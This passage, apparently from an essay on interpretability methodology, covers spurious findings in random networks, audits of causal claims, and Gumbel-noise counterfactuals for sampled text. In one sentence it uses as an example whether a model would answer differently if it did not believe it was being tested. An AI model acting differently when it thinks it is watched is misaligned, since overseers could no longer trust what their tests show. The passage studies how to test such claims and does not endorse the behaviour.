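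Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on networks that could not solve the task. They used Mary-and-John prompts to test whether language models store the order of the names as a single variable. With a nonlinear map, swapping this variable gave the predicted answer every time, even in models with random weights. On the task of deciding whether (w = x) = (y = z), nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy in a random network. But for one algorithm, in which a variable stores a copy of w, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity.

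Restricting the search to rotations gave more informative results. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think this supports the view that networks store information along directions, but admit they cannot justify the inference formally. They offer no general rule for how flexible a map should be.

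Testing on new data catches some of these matches. The nonlinear map failed when the test prompts contained names absent from training. But the disputed direction in GPT-2's perceptron worked on new names, so passing this test doesn't show that the network uses the variable.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many small regions that some passed by chance.

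*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 film reviews, several of the main directions in which its activations varied were significantly correlated with the review's sentiment, and a probe predicted that sentiment better than chance. The paper also collects earlier findings of this kind, such as seemingly interpretable features that sparse autoencoders found in random transformers.

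Chance is only part of the explanation. A random network still transforms its input, so its activations differ between a review that contains "awful" and one that contains "wonderful". A probe can pick up this difference, but that doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

The paper's first remedy is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights, and to count only results that exceed those from the random networks. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Vig and colleagues had already made such a comparison in their study of gender bias. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar" because passing it does not rule out other explanations of the trained network.

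### Matching claims to evidence

Two position papers from 2026 propose that interpretability researchers adopt habits from causal inference. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the exact quantity behind each claim, the interventions that would measure it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out. They apply this to common kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
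|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse | The activations contain this information | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of prompts |
| Adding a vector reliably makes the model more polite | The vector gives some control over politeness | Whether the model itself has a variable for politeness |

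In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, depending on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues accept that the mismatch may reflect unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu ask for more formal disclosure. Besides examining ten papers by hand, they had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. The coders recorded none of the 30 as having a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, but an abstract would rarely reveal such a section, so this result is little evidence of what the papers contain. The smaller audit is better evidence because it searched the main texts, though a single person coded it and the papers were not a random sample.

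The larger audit is more informative about what abstracts emphasise. Depending on how they resolved disagreements between coders, Lin and Liu counted 19 to 26 of the 30 papers as reporting a good score, such as high faithfulness, instead of stating the assumptions that would make the score evidence for a mechanism. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, giving the same label in only 57% of cases.

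Lin and Liu propose that papers making causal claims list their assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For a circuit, one assumption would be that the listed components include every route to the behaviour. They recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. The proposal is still useful, because a patching score doesn't show whether anyone looked for a second circuit.

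### Are counterfactual claims unverifiable?

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about a model's output "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Whether this is true depends on what the counterfactual claim is about.

One of their examples is the claim that a set of components was necessary for the model's answer to a particular prompt. They express this claim by comparing the model's output on that prompt with its output on the same prompt when the components are set to zero. But an experimenter can compute both outputs with two forward passes. She has to decide whether later components may respond to the change, but she can run the network both ways and report both results.

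The statement is much more plausible for human concepts. The question "Would the model have answered differently if it had not believed that it was being tested?" doesn't specify which activations to change, or what to change them to. The experimenter needs a map from the concept to the activations, and the results on flexible maps show that many maps can fit the same data. Two maps can lead to different interventions and different answers, as with the two ways of changing the "first input" on (0, 1). The experimenter can measure the exact effect of each intervention by rerunning the model, but this doesn't show that either one removed the belief and nothing else.

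### Sampled text and the random draws behind it

If the outcome is sampled text, even changing a named activation and rerunning the model may not show what it would have written on a particular occasion, because that also depends on the random draws. Resampling a sentence many times shows only how often a decision changes.

Suppose a model's next word is "Paris" with probability 50%, "Rome" with 30% and "London" with 20%, and an intervention changes these to 30%, 50% and 20%. In the original run the model wrote "London". The word it would have written after the intervention, given the same random numbers, depends on how the program turns those numbers into words. One kind of program draws a single number between 0 and 1 and gives each word a stretch of that range as long as its probability.

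| Sampling method | Word after the intervention, if it was "London" before |
|---|---|
| One number, with the words in the order Paris, Rome, London | always "London" |
| One number, with the words in the order Paris, London, Rome | always "Rome" |
| Separate Gumbel noise for each word | "London" in 83% of cases, "Rome" in 17% |

With the first order, "London" occupies the range from 0.8 to 1 before and after the intervention. With the second, it moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.3–0.5, and "Rome" covers its old range. The three methods' probabilities match before the intervention and also match after it, so no amount of data on how often each word appears could distinguish them.

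Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the third method. It adds random noise U, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel, to the logit of every token:

next token = the token with the largest (logit + U).

Adding Gumbel noise to the model's score for each possible next token, then choosing the token with the highest total, reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly. Once the noise is fixed, the text is fully determined, so an experimenter who saved the noise can change an activation or a weight, reuse the noise and read the counterfactual text. If only the text is available, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values at random from those that would have produced it, and reuse them in the altered model. They acknowledge that Gumbel noise is a modelling choice, and defend it by its simplicity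 and its long use in research on how people choose between options.

They applied this to a version of GPT-2 XL whose weights had been edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome in the counterfactual version, and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one text, a museum that Bernard le Gendre had founded in Paris in 1308 became one that Pope Hadrian had founded in Rome in 1108. The edit may have altered more than the location, or the model may associate popes with Rome. The edit also changed unrelated Wikipedia sentences by 10 to 15%, although it was the most precise intervention they tested.

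Nobody can save or replay the noise behind text written by a person. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from a language model's probabilities for a student's text, then uses it to generate alternative versions and control how closely they resemble the original. These versions show what the model would have produced, which matches what the student would have written only if the model approximates the student's writing well.

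### Training data and closed models

Questions about training data take more compute to answer because they require rerunning training. To find out whether a document caused a model to give some answer, an experimenter would have to train the model again without it, keeping the initial weights, the order of the other documents and all other random choices the same. Measuring the effects of groups of documents raises the problem of subsets again, with millions of documents instead of 144 heads.

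Comparisons that take less compute answer different questions. Ravfogel and colleagues generated text from Llama 3 8B and from its instruction-trained version using the same sampling noise. In one pair of texts, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. The comparison shows how the whole extra stage of training changed the text, but not whether any particular training example caused the change. Editing a fact in the weights can't replace training on different texts either, because a model trained from the start on texts that put the Louvre in Rome might differ from the edited one in many other ways.

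Very small networks are easy to retrain, and retraining can change the conclusions of an analysis. *How far can observation take us* compares two XOR networks, one trained with noise added to the inputs and one without. Both learned the task, but their circuits ranked differently. In the network trained without noise, one circuit was more robust to small disturbances and another did better on inputs far from the training data. An explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another trained on slightly different data.

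Someone who can reach a closed model only through its developer's interface can edit prompts and collect answers, but can't set activations. If the interface doesn't reveal the random draws used in sampling, they also can't determine individual counterfactuals about sampled text. If the developer may update the model between two queries, they have to assume temporal stability, as with Holland's patients.

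An outsider can experiment on an open model instead and assume that the closed one works the same way. Epidemiologists make a similar assumption when they apply a trial's results from one country to patients in another, and Joshi and colleagues recommend borrowing epidemiological methods for deciding when an effect carries over. The closed model's developer could check the assumption by running the same patch on that model.
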